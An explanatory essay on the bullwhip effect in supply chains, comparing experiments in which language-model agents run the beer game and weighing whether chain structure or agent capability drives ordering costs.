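# Why a more capable agent can worsen a supply chain run by several agents

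## How orders swing in a chain where each agent sees only its neighbour

A supply chain is a line of businesses that pass goods down towards a customer and orders up towards a factory. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put a language model in charge of ordering at each of four businesses in a chain, then replaced one of the models with one built to reason at greater length. When they did this at any business except the retailer, that business's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose.

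On its face this is odd, because better ordering by one business ought to help its neighbours, or at least leave them no worse off. The explanation has to start from an older observation. Orders tend to swing more widely than sales, and the swings grow with distance from the customer. Procter & Gamble found that its distributors' orders for diapers varied by more than consumer demand could account for. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders to the printer division swung more than customers' purchases did, and orders to the company's chip division swung more again. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, report both cases and define the bullwhip effect by them: orders to a supplier vary more than sales to the buyer, and the distortion grows as it moves upstream, towards the factory. (Downstream is the other direction, towards the customer.)

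The usual measure of how much orders swing is order variance, the average squared distance of a business's orders from their mean over some period. A shop that orders 4 cases every week has an order variance of zero. One that alternates between 0 and 8 also averages 4 cases a week, but its order variance is 16. Its supplier has to keep capacity for the 8s and pay for it during the 0s, through overtime, spare warehouse space and premium freight. Lee and colleagues cite trade estimates that put the excess costs at 12.5% to 25%.

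### The beer game

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described this amplification in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*. The classroom exercise that grew out of his work, the beer distribution game or beer game, is still the standard way to study it. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) gives the rules as MIT played it. A team has four players, who each run one stage of the chain, either the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Every week, each player receives any goods that have arrived and ships what the downstream neighbour has ordered, as far as stock allows. The player's only decision is how much to order from the next stage up. The factory orders from its own production line, which has no capacity limit.

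Delay and costs make that one decision hard. An order takes time to reach the supplier, and the goods take time to come back. The retailer waits about three weeks if the wholesaler has stock, and longer if the wholesaler has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog, meaning goods that a customer has ordered and the player has not yet shipped, costs $1.00 a week. Because running short costs twice as much as holding too much, a player who knew the odds of every level of demand would aim to have enough in two weeks out of three (1.00 divided by 1.50).

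Players do not know the odds of different levels of customer demand, and only the retailer sees the cards that show customers' orders. Because of this information asymmetry, the other players see only their own stock and backlog, the goods arriving, and the order slips from the stage below. The rules also forbid talking, although Sterman concedes that people seated around one board could glance at each other's piles of pennies and hear each other groan. Software agents get no such cues, so the rule restricts them more than it did the students.

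Sterman's games started in balance, with 12 cases in stock at each stage and customers buying 4 a week. In week 5 customers began buying 8 a week and kept doing so until the end. This was the only outside change to the chain. Across the eleven teams whose records he kept, retailers' orders peaked around week 16 and factories' orders around week 20, at an average of 32 cases. The variance of factory orders averaged 5.5 times that of retail orders. Teams' costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman had tuned by simulation and limited to the same information.

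### How sensible buyers produce the effect

Sterman attributed much of the swings in orders to the players, who tended to lose track of their supply line, the goods they had ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues asked whether the swings would occur even if nobody made a mistake.

They began with a case in which orders vary no more than demand. They assumed that past demand doesn't help predict future demand, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order has no extra cost, and prices never change. The best policy is then an order-up-to rule with a constant target, under which the buyer orders enough each period to bring stock plus supply line, minus backlog, up to that target. The buyer therefore orders exactly what customers took in the previous period. Orders have the same variance as demand, and the pattern of customer demand passes upstream unchanged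 through a chain of any length.

Dropping the four conditions one at a time gives the four operational causes of the bullwhip effect. In each case the buyer does the right thing for its own business.

- **Demand signal processing.** When demand can drift, a buyer who sees a jump in sales reasonably expects more of the same, raises its target, and orders the extra sales plus an extra cushion.
- **The rationing game.** When goods are scarce and the supplier shares them out in proportion to orders, each buyer asks for more than it wants in order to get a larger share.
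- **Order batching.** When every order carries a fixed cost, a shop that sells 4 cases a week may order 16 every fourth week, which takes its order variance from zero to 48.
- **Price variations.** When the supplier's price moves up and down, a buyer stocks up at the low price and then orders little or nothing until the pile has shrunk.

The beer game leaves out most of this. Prices stay constant, orders carry no fixed charge, and no supplier has two customers who might compete for scarce goods. Demand signal processing remains, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it could explain a good part of what happens in the game, because players who have been told nothing about demand are justified in looking for clues in their incoming orders. Having played the game themselves, they grant that people also forget the supply line.

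Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player the distribution of customer demand, so that nobody had any reason to revise a forecast. The bullwhip effect still appeared, so rational behaviour can't fully explain how people play, even though it is enough to produce the effect.

### One rise in demand, followed up the chain

A small calculation shows how the signal grows. Every stage uses an order-up-to rule with a target of three times its forecast of incoming orders. When an order arrives, the stage moves its forecast 20% of the way towards the size of that order. We ignore delays for now, so each stage reacts at once to the stage below.

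Customers have been buying 4 cases a week for a long time, so every forecast is 4 and every target is 12. Then customers buy 8. The retailer's forecast moves a fifth of the way from 4 to 8, to 4.8, and its target rises from 12 to 14.4. It has to replace the 8 cases it has just sold and add 2.4 to reach the new target, so it orders 10.4. The wholesaler sees only this order, not the customers' purchases, and applies the same rule to 10.4.

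| Stage | Order received | New forecast | New target | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 8.0 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Wholesaler | 10.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Distributor | 14.2 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Factory | 20.4 | 7.3 | 21.8 | 30.2 |

Each stage multiplies the change it sees by 1.6, because it passes on the change itself (the 1) and adds three times 20% of it (the 0.6). Customers bought 4 more than before, so after four stages the factory order is 26.2 above its old level.

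Customers go on buying 8, while the retailer's orders fall from their peak of 10.4 to 9.9, then 9.5, and eventually 8. By then the retailer has ordered 12 cases more than it sold, which is exactly the rise in its target from 12 to 24. The wholesaler sees only the size of each order, so it can't tell this one-off restocking from lasting demand, and it builds up stock for a level of business that will never come. The swing is largest at the factory, where orders fall from 30.2 to 22.4 and then 16.9, drop below 8 in the eighth period, and reach about 7.2 by the eleventh. A factory that had hired enough workers to produce 30 would by then be producing less than customers buy.

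Putting the delays back makes the swings larger. A target has to cover demand until new goods arrive, so a longer delay calls for a larger multiple of the forecast. A common choice is the delay plus one, which gives a multiple of three for a delay of two periods and five for a delay of four. With a multiple of five, each stage would double the change it saw, and the factory's first order would be 68.

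### How much variance each stage adds

The worked example follows one permanent jump. For demand that varies all the time, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, derive the factor by which a stage using this rule multiplies the variance of the orders it receives:

G = 1 + 2ab + 2a²b² / (2 − b)

Here a is the target multiple, which is the number of periods of forecast demand that the stage aims to have in stock and on order. The forecast weight, b, is the share of the gap between the old forecast and the latest order that the stage closes each time it updates its forecast. With a = 3 and b = 0.2 as above, the three terms are 1, 1.2 and 0.4, so G = 2.6.

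The number is easy to check by hand. Suppose demand is one unit higher than usual for a single period. The stage orders 1.6 units extra in that period. Its forecast then falls back, and it orders slightly less than usual: 0.12 less, then 0.096 less, and so on, with each reduction four-fifths the size of the previous one. If demand is independent across periods, the variance of the stage's orders is the variance of demand times the sum of the squares of these responses. The first response contributes 2.56 and the rest add 0.04, for a total of 2.6.

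Over four stages the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.6 to the fourth power, or about 46. The factor can be higher because the rule amplifies quick swings in orders more than slow ones, so quick swings make up a larger share of the variation at each successive stage.

G depends heavily on the forecast weight, b. At b = 0 the stage never changes its forecast, so G is 1 and there is no bullwhip effect. At b = 1 the stage takes the latest order as its whole forecast, and G is 25. A language model has no explicit a or b, but any agent that places orders reacts strongly or weakly to changes in the orders it receives, and the formula shows how much the strength of that reaction can matter. The formula does not show whether a more capable agent would react strongly or weakly. Such an agent might recognise noise and not react to it, or it might follow its neighbour's orders closely, which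 may keep its own stock at a good level while sending larger swings to everyone upstream.

The figure of 2.6 is of limited use because it assumes a linear rule, under which a stage with too much stock places a negative order and sends goods back, which no beer game allows. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, customers order a whole number from 0 to 8, each equally likely, so demand has a variance of 6.7. Multiplying that variance by 46 would give the factory's orders a standard deviation of more than 17 around an average of 4, which this rule could produce only by repeatedly placing negative orders. The formula is better at showing which way variance moves, and what drives it, than at predicting its size. In Sterman's human teams, order variance grew by a factor of 5.5 from retailer to factory, or about 1.8 per stage if spread evenly over the three steps.

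The other assumption is that demand is independent from one period to the next, and it has an awkward consequence. If demand really is independent and its distribution is known, there is nothing to forecast. A constant target is best, and a stage with b = 0.2 is chasing noise. Lee and colleagues study the opposite case, in which high demand tends to follow high demand and updating the forecast is correct. Write r for the correlation between one period's demand and the next, and L for the delay in periods. Their result, put as a ratio, is that a cost-minimising retailer multiplies variance by

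1 + 2r(1 − r^(L+1))(1 − r^(L+2)) / (1 − r)

For r = 0.5 and a delay of two periods this comes to 2.64. A sensible retailer facing correlated demand therefore amplifies orders almost exactly as much as a retailer who over-reacts to random demand. The two can't be told apart by order variance alone, so a bullwhip effect among language models is not necessarily a sign of human-like error. In Jiang and colleagues' game demand is independent, so correlated demand can't justify forecast-chasing for the chain as a whole. It is less clear what an agent in the middle should do, because the orders it receives already depend on another agent's judgement.

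### What a language model does in the game

Replacing the players with language models changes little in the mechanics. An ordinary program keeps the records, moves the goods and calculates the costs. Each period, for each stage, it sends the model a written description of the local situation. In Jiang and colleagues' version, this gives the round, the agent's place in the chain, its stock and backlog, the deliveries arriving, and the latest order from downstream (for the retailer, customer demand). The program also repeats the two unit costs, 0.5 and 1.0, and instructs the model to choose an order that keeps cost low. The model reasons in writing and ends its answer with a whole number in brackets, which the program enters as the order. Long and colleagues use a similar setup, but their message also includes the agent's last order and last delivery, and the model must give the number in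 a fixed machine-readable format.

Neither team's messages give the agents an ordering formula. Any target an agent has, and how strongly it reacts to a surprise, therefore depend on how the model interprets a few lines of numbers.

The costs of 0.5 and 1.0 have become standard. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses them when it has language models stand in for eleven groups of managers over 48 weeks, and *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for AI agents, uses them too. Other details vary enough to affect comparisons of results.

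| Version | Customer demand | Length | Who places the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterman | 4, then 8 from week 5 | about 36 weeks | people at all four stages |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0 to 8 at random | 20 periods | language models at all four stages |
| Long and colleagues | 4, then 8 from week 5 | 20 or 25 weeks | language models at all four stages |
| *EnterpriseBench* | 100, then 400 from week 2 | 25 weeks | a language model at the retailer, fixed rules elsewhere |

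The table does not show that the two studies set different goals. Sterman's players each put a dollar in a pot that went to the team with the lowest total cost, so a wholesaler who saved money at the factory's expense hurt its own chance of winning. Jiang and colleagues tell each agent to keep down its local cost, which is the holding and backlog cost of its own stage. An agent can therefore follow its instructions while raising its neighbours' costs.

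## The view that structure outweighs individual skill

If delays and missing information are enough to make orders swing, the skill of any one player may not count for much. On this structural view, a player's results depend mainly on its position in the chain, what it can see and how long its goods take to arrive, so a better player in one position will do little for the chain as a whole and may even harm it. Researchers at MIT have made similar arguments about human managers since the 1950s. For language models, the best evidence comes from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

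### Six teams and two families of model

Jiang and colleagues wanted agents that differed in reasoning ability and little else. They used different models and sent them all the same messages, because telling a single model to play a shrewd manager in one game and a dull one in the next would have tested how well it could play a role. The ordinary agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1. The upgraded agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5, which are reasoning models, trained to work through long intermediate steps before answering. The ordinary models also wrote out some reasoning before each order, as instructed, so the experiment compares weaker and stronger reasoners rather than models that reason and models that don't.

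Jiang and colleagues justify the ranking with standard tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and software engineering, on which R1 and GPT-5 beat their ordinary counterparts. They concede that they can't see how the companies trained these models, so something other than reasoning might explain a difference in play. The DeepSeek comparison is better controlled because V3 and R1 share an architecture. By late 2026 all four models were more than a year old.

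Each family supplied six teams. One team had four ordinary agents and one had four reasoning agents. The other four teams each had a single reasoning agent, at the retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory. Every team played 32 games of 20 periods in which agents saw only their own stage, and another 32 in which they also saw stock and backlog at the other stages. In total, the teams played 768 games and placed just over 61,000 orders.

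Each stage began with 12 units in stock, and customer demand averaged 4. Orders took two periods to travel up a stage and goods took two periods to come back down, so goods that the wholesaler ordered in period 6 arrived in period 10 at the earliest. The factory waited three periods for its own production. An agent that ordered too much placed several more orders before it saw the consequences.

At the start of a game without sharing, the agent receives a message saying that it cannot see stock or backlog at other stages and must decide from its own situation alone. The message for each period repeats this and gives the agent no character to play.

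Two details of the wording affect how to read the results. Jiang and colleagues define each agent's goal as minimizing its own cost, but the instruction in the message is only to "minimize the cost", without specifying whose. An agent told to look only at its own stage will probably take this to mean its own cost. The printed messages also omit the range of customer demand, although the researchers present their experiment as a test of what happens when players know the distribution, as Croson and Donohue's players did. If the models received only what the paper prints, an agent in the middle of the chain had good reason to search its incoming orders for clues about demand, and some of the resulting swings came from missing information rather than poor judgement.

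In the games with sharing, the agents see extra data and are also told to use what they can see to make "globally optimal decisions", so their goal is different too. The results that follow come from the games without sharing.

### What a single upgrade did

In every team, orders varied more the closer they were to the factory. With four ordinary agents, order variance grew along the chain by 82.3% in the DeepSeek team and 74.2% in the GPT team. With four reasoning agents, it grew by 79.8% and 74.3%. The reasoning teams had lower order variance overall, but replacing all four agents barely changed how much the variance grew along the chain, which supports the structural view.

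The four mixed teams in each family showed the same growth in variance. Jiang and colleagues used a sign test to check whether variance rose from one stage to the next more often than chance would produce, and found a significant rise in every mixed team.

Compared with the all-ordinary team, mixed teams with a reasoning agent at the wholesaler, distributor or factory had higher order variance. The reasoning agent lowered its own stage's cost but raised the total cost of the chain.

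The other three stages therefore lost more than the chain as a whole did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upgrade cuts the wholesaler's cost from 200 to 160 while the chain's total cost rises from 700 to 730. The combined cost of the other three stages then rises from 500 to 570, an increase of 70, compared with 30 for the whole chain. Anyone who judged the upgrade by the wholesaler's cost alone would call it a success.

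Jiang and colleagues plot the costs of the mixed teams without printing the amounts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report the same experiment in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, a three-page conference abstract, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The abstract shows the same cost pattern for the DeepSeek teams, and its order variances match those in the longer paper.

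The retailer was the exception, as a reasoning agent there moderately reduced order variance. In the DeepSeek team every stage improved slightly, while in the GPT team the lower stages hardly changed and the factory avoided its most extreme swings. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the exception, but it fits the structural view well. A retailer that reasons better is working from accurate information about customers, and every stage above it then receives steadier orders.

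Research on people partly supports this view. *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering*, which fed data from a laboratory experiment into a simulation, found that biased ordering by the retailer raised relative costs elsewhere in the chain, while similar ordering by a wholesaler, distributor or factory raised costs at its own stage. If that pattern holds, a better retailer should help everyone above it, and a better wholesaler should help mainly itself. This agrees with the local saving that Jiang and colleagues found, but it gives no reason to expect the total cost to rise.

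### Why better reasoning might do harm

Jiang and colleagues begin their explanation with the distorted orders that reach an upstream agent. A reasoning model acting as the wholesaler receives the same order quantity from the retailer as an ordinary model would. It can infer more from that number, but it cannot remove the distortion. It therefore responds more thoroughly to a signal that is partly noise, and does so in the way that keeps its own cost down. Its neighbours have to cope with the resulting orders and deliveries.

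The simple chain from the previous section shows how this could work. Customer demand again jumps from 4 cases to 8, but the wholesaler now spots changes faster and moves its forecast 50% of the way towards each new order instead of 20%. The other three stages behave as before. The retailer still orders 10.4 cases. The wholesaler's forecast now rises from 4 to 7.2 instead of 5.3, its target rises from 12 to 21.6, and it orders 20.

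| Stage | First order, all stages slow | First order, wholesaler quick |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Wholesaler | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Distributor | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| Factory | 30.2 | 45.0 |

The quick wholesaler's forecast is more accurate, since the retailer's orders will eventually settle at 8 and 7.2 is much closer to that than 5.3. Yet the factory's first order is 50% larger. This example shows that a more accurate forecast at one stage can coincide with wider swings at the stages above it. It is not a model of Jiang and colleagues' result, because demand never shifts permanently in their game and nobody has shown that reasoning models revise their forecasts faster than ordinary ones.

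People in the same position also reason their way to false conclusions. In Sterman's games, customers' orders rose once and then stayed level. After each game, he asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had been ordering. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. Players at the factory and the distributor tended to draw the biggest waves. Some players refused to believe the real pattern when they saw the order cards. The sketches fairly summarized the orders the players had received, and a more capable player with the same order slips might have drawn the same wave with more confidence.

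Jiang and colleagues argue that two traits turn this lack of information into higher costs. The first, which they call the primary explanation, is neglect of the supply line, the lapse that Sterman saw in his players, which leads an agent to order the same goods twice. They argue that stronger reasoning amplifies the overreaction it ought to correct. The second is self-interest, since an upgraded agent lowers its own cost whatever that does to the rest of the chain. In their account the traits work together, because neglecting the supply line gives an agent a narrow picture of the chain, and self-interest leads it to act on that picture without regard to its neighbours.

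This account doesn't easily explain why a reasoning agent at the factory also raised total cost while lowering its own. Swings in a wholesaler's orders hurt the distributor and the factory, but swings in the factory's orders hurt nobody above it, because its production line always delivers. Wide swings don't add cost in themselves either, since the game charges only for stock and backlog.

Under the rules of the game, that harm can only have travelled down the chain through deliveries, though Jiang and colleagues report nothing about late deliveries that would confirm this. A factory that keeps less stock saves 0.5 per case per period but runs short more often, and each case it fails to ship costs it 1.0 per period. If the stages below are also short, the same missing case can cost the distributor, the wholesaler and the retailer 1.0 each. A factory that counts only its own backlog would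 then see a quarter of the damage. An upgraded wholesaler or distributor can cause harm in the same way. Because this harm has little to do with distorted orders, distorted information may account for less of the rise in total cost than the structural view suggests.

### "Structure produces behavior"

The claim behind this view is older than the beer game. *History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) describes how General Electric managers came to Jay Forrester in 1956 and 1957 about a household appliance plant in Kentucky. The plant would run three shifts, seven days a week, then lay off half its workers two or three years later. The managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester doubted this and worked through the plant's operations by hand in a notebook. Each line covered one week, with columns for employees, production, backlog and inventory, and he used each week's figures to work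 out the next change in production. Production rose and fell even when he held customer demand constant, so the plant's own operations were causing the booms and layoffs.

The notebook exercise grew into the beer game, which instructors use to teach that "structure produces behavior". Each team tends to blame its trouble on the customers or on one hopeless colleague. The instructors then pin up all the teams' results side by side, and the players see that teams of different people produced much the same curves.

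Sterman's players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. He fitted an ordering rule to each of them and found that their habits differed widely, yet the teams went through the same cycle of shortage, heavy ordering and glut. He concluded that the behaviour of a whole organisation "may be relatively insensitive" to how its individual members make decisions. Forrester went further in an interview that Martinez-Moyano draws on, listing among the game's lessons that structure dominates people's decisions and that free will is more constrained than people like to admit.

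This view implies that managers should stop looking for someone to blame. MIT News reports a beer game session in which Nelson Repenning, a management scholar at MIT, told participants that firing people is "a remarkably low-leverage intervention" in any moderately complex system. Replacing a language model with a more capable one is like firing a manager and hiring a cleverer one. Long and colleagues, who devote much of their research on language models to the choice of model, also attribute the classic bullwhip effect to the structure of the chain.

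The strength of the claim depends on what counts as structure. Peter Senge, whose 1990 book *The Fifth Discipline* brought the beer game to a wide readership, included the stages, the delays and the limited information at each stage. In a passage that Martinez-Moyano quotes, he also included "the goals, costs, perceptions, and fears" behind people's orders. If goals and perceptions are part of the structure, then giving an agent a new goal, or replacing it with one that perceives more, changes the structure. The claim then becomes very hard to refute, and it no longer conflicts with the idea that capability or objectives decide the outcome.

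Jiang and colleagues write that structure and information asymmetry often outweigh individual ability. This claim requires the narrower meaning of structure, the layout of the chain, because it contrasts structure with the quality of the agents. But the two causes they propose, neglect of the supply line and self-interest, are properties of the agents, and would count as structure only under a definition as broad as Senge's.

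Structure in the narrow sense, meaning the layout of the chain, does not determine the outcome by itself. Sterman's tuned ordering rule far outperformed his human teams in the same chain. In their own game, Jiang and colleagues gave all four stages a fixed rule that set each stage's target from a moving average of recent sales and subtracted the goods already on their way. They found no significant bullwhip effect (p = 0.37). This does not prove there was no effect, and they ran the test for another purpose, to argue that fixed rules make poor stand-ins for people. Still, the layout did not force a detectable bullwhip effect regardless of who was playing. When they trained two reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, to play the same game, the effect was significant (p < 0.001).

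Senge's own advice assumes that players have some room to do better. His two rules are to remember the beer you have ordered but not yet received, and not to panic. He also told Martinez-Moyano of a worry that people leave the game blaming structure, not themselves, for what happened.

Two factory players in Sterman's records show that one person could make the swing in orders larger or smaller, but could not undo what had happened earlier in the chain. At a team called Grizzly, the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases a week to 20. The factory player ignored everything already in production and raised the factory's orders from 4 to 50, nearly three times the distributor's increase. At a team called Suds, the factory player kept full account of the goods on order and corrected only about a third of any shortfall each week. The factory's orders rose by only 85% as much as the distributor's,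 although this player faced the same delays and had the same kind of order slips as the one at Grizzly. But by then the distributor at Suds was ordering as many as 50 cases a week for customers who were buying 8, and the factory player could not reverse those orders.

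## The view that agent capability matters most

On this view, capability decides the outcome because a team of better agents creates smaller swings to begin with. If all four players at Suds had been as steady as the one at the factory, the orders reaching the factory would have been much less inflated. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) write that "model selection matters most" in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an article for managers based on the same line of experiments as their research paper.

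### Replacing all four agents at once

Long and colleagues put the same model in charge of all four stages, so each of their comparisons upgrades every stage at once. They used Sterman's demand pattern, and in the basic version no agent saw another stage's data. They ran each game repeatedly (30 times per model in the 25-week version) and averaged the total cost. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the average cost by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick cut it by 82%.

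Their human benchmark comes from more than 100 business undergraduates at Georgia Tech who played the game in class in 2024 and 2025.

| Who placed the orders | Total cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams, mean | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| A small Qwen model | 728 |

GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick beat the average student team, and Long and colleagues conclude that the best models can outdo "human experts". But the students were not experts, and four teams with costs between 4,700 and 8,800 raised the student average, making it easier to beat. The other seven teams all had lower costs than either model's average. The best team's cost was 695.5, lower than even the Qwen model's. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, whose cost reached 208,920.

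Such a wide range is evidence for the capability view. The student teams all faced the same chain and the same delays, yet the worst of the eleven paid more than twelve times as much as the best. Teams can go through the same cycle of shortage and glut, as Sterman's did, and still end up with very different costs.

Some of the model labels in Long and colleagues' paper are questionable. The main text credits the lowest-cost result to Qwen-3 4B, a 2025 model that can reason at length, but the appendix lists the same result under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model that is not a reasoning model. If the appendix is right, the best team in the table contained no reasoning models. The paper also classes Llama 4 Maverick as a reasoning model, although Meta released it as a general-purpose one. It calls Maverick smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, but Maverick has about 400 billion parameters in total and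 uses 17 billion at a time. The 82% saving therefore shows what a newer generation of model can do, but it is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. The step from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini is a better test of reasoning, although those two models also differ in other ways.

Capability may also not matter most, because the right data about customers helped one weak model about as much as replacing it with a better one. In one variant, a fifth agent that could see the whole chain gave the GPT-4o mini teams five weeks of customer demand data and an analysis of how volatile demand was. Their cost fell from 7,093 to 2,171, almost exactly the cost of GPT-5 mini teams with no help.

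### How a better team could calm the chain

Long and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models decide. Newer models frequently applied an order-up-to rule without being given one, while older ones often couldn't explain their orders coherently.

An order-up-to rule can almost eliminate the swings if its target is fixed. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), a program ordered up to a fixed target at every stage of a beer game with random demand. The variance of each stage's orders was 1.06 to 1.19 times that of customer demand.

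A target that moves with recent orders works much less well. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested such a rule in a four-company chain, with the same 20% forecast weight as the earlier worked example. The retailer's orders varied about 6 times as much as customer demand, and those of the company at the top of the chain about 41 times as much. The two games differ in length, delays and the treatment of unfilled orders, so the moving target can't account for the whole gap. But even after a model has found the order-up-to rule, much of the skill lies in judging when a surprise justifies a new target.

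The worked example shows how much good judgement could help. Every stage moved its forecast 20% of the way towards each new order, and the factory's first order was 30.2. If all four stages moved their forecasts only 5% of the way, each would multiply the change in the orders it received by 1.15 instead of 1.6, and the factory's first order would be 11.0. If only the wholesaler did this, the factory's first order would still fall to 22.8.

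In this simple model, a calmer agent helps whether or not its neighbours change. But Jiang and colleagues saw order variance rise after most upgrades of a single agent, which suggests that a stronger reasoner among ordinary agents does not simply order more calmly.

### What a uniform upgrade did in the other experiment

The cost totals that Jiang and colleagues report for their teams of four identical agents partly support the capability view too.

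| Team | DeepSeek, total cost | GPT, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary agents | 751 | 642 |
| Four ordinary agents, stock and backlog shared | 585 | 586 |
| Four reasoning agents | 487 | 567 |
| Four reasoning agents, stock and backlog shared | 407 | 412 |

A uniform upgrade saved more than sharing data did, 35% versus 22% for DeepSeek and 12% versus 9% for GPT. The GPT difference is only 19 cost units, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how much total costs varied between games, so it could be chance. The DeepSeek difference, 98 units, is less likely to be. If anything, the comparison is biased towards sharing, because the agents that shared data were also told to make globally optimal decisions.

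Once the agents could see one another's stock and backlog, upgrading all four saved about 30% in both families. In the GPT teams, sharing and upgrading together saved 230 units, well above the 130 saved by adding their separate effects. GPT-5 seems to have needed the extra data to use its full capability. In the DeepSeek teams, the two savings overlapped, so the combination saved less than their sum.

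These savings came even though a uniform upgrade barely changed the bullwhip effect, the growth in order variance along the chain. That growth is measured by comparing upstream stages with downstream ones, so it can stay the same while orders become steadier at every stage. The median order variance fell by 34% in the DeepSeek teams and by 40% in the GPT teams.

In these experiments, the claim that structure outweighs individual ability therefore fits the results of upgrading one agent, but not of upgrading all four. Long and colleagues never mixed models within a team, so their large savings don't contradict the harm that Jiang and colleagues found. A firm that reads about replacing all four agents should not expect the same result from replacing one.

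### Reasoning ability in people

Research on human players points the same way. Psychologists measure cognitive reflection with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but those who stop to check find that it costs 5 cents. The puzzles need little mathematics and mainly measure whether someone questions the first answer that comes to mind.

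*Decision Making and Cognition in Multi-Echelon Supply Chains* (Narayanan and Moritz, 2015) studied cognitive reflection in the beer game. Chains run by people with more of this trait had lower costs and less order variance, and their orders grew less on the way upstream. The trait might help because a player who pauses after a sudden large order may consider whether the neighbour is only restocking, instead of responding with an equally large order.

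The result is a limited guide to upgrading software. It concerns chains made up of reflective people, so it is closer to upgrading every agent than to upgrading one. It also can't isolate the effect of reflection, because people who score high on it may be better with numbers or more interested in the game, and either could lower costs. Researchers who swap language models have a similar problem isolating the effect of one ability.

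### Strength on benchmarks and skill at ordering

The capability view depends on what "capable" means. It could mean benchmark strength, which is a model's scores on standard tests of mathematics, science or programming, or ordering skill, which is how low a supply chain's costs are when the model places its orders. Anyone choosing a model for a supply chain wants ordering skill, but published rankings mostly measure benchmark strength.

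Jiang and colleagues ranked their models by benchmark strength, but they also cite the reasoning teams' lower costs as support for that ranking. Using the same costs to show that stronger models order better would be circular, so the ranking has to rest on the benchmark scores alone. That leaves two comparisons, one in each model family. The stronger model did better in both, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

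Capability tracks cost less consistently across model families. GPT-5 is newer than DeepSeek-R1 and generally scores higher on benchmarks, yet without sharing, a team of four GPT-5 agents had a cost of 567, compared with 487 for four R1 agents. With sharing, the two teams' costs were almost equal. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in order variance between these teams and concluded that the two models had converged on a near-optimal strategy.

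Long and colleagues' 25-week games show a larger reversal. Teams running on Qwen-3 4B, a model small enough for a laptop, had an average cost of 1,585, while teams running on GPT-5 mini, which is much stronger on general tests, averaged 3,927. A gap this large in the weaker model's favor would be very surprising if ordering skill closely followed benchmark strength.

Some models fail because they don't give their order in the required format. Long and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did this in over 25% of cases. These failures don't show how much the models would have ordered, and they may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In the prompt they print, Long and colleagues tell the model to start its reply with the order, then give a sample line with a note that the reply should end like that. Jiang and colleagues asked only for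 a whole number in brackets at the end, and with that instruction R1 ran the chain at the lowest cost of any model they tested without sharing.

A format failure can still do damage, because the program has to enter an order anyway. In the first round of tests by Amar, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, mostly because the model's output reached the length limit. The program entered each failure as an order of zero. After Amar tripled the limit, seven calls still failed because the model used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. The supplier can't tell these failures from a company ordering nothing because its warehouse is full.

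### What newer models do

Two studies from November 2026 used newer models than either main experiment did, again with the same model at every stage.

Joo and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their game uses the same random demand, delays, unit costs and starting stock as Jiang and colleagues' game, but lasts 40 days instead of 20 periods. They also gave the agents more help by telling them the range of customer demand, showing them their own supply lines and past orders, and instructing them to keep down the cost of the whole chain. The study mainly examines how the agents respond to a warning that a typhoon may close a port, but it includes games with no warning in which the port stays open.

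| Who placed the orders | Total cost over 40 days |
|---|---|
| Fixed-target rule | 593 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 |
| Rule fitted to Sterman's players | 1,284 |

On average, orders varied less than customer demand at every stage, whichever model placed them. This is a marked change from the older models and further evidence that the chain's layout does not produce the bullwhip effect by itself. But an agent can avoid the bullwhip effect and still order poorly. The Claude models' smooth orders kept more stock in the chain than it needed, so the chain cost 44% more to run with Opus than with the fixed-target rule, and 77% more with Sonnet.

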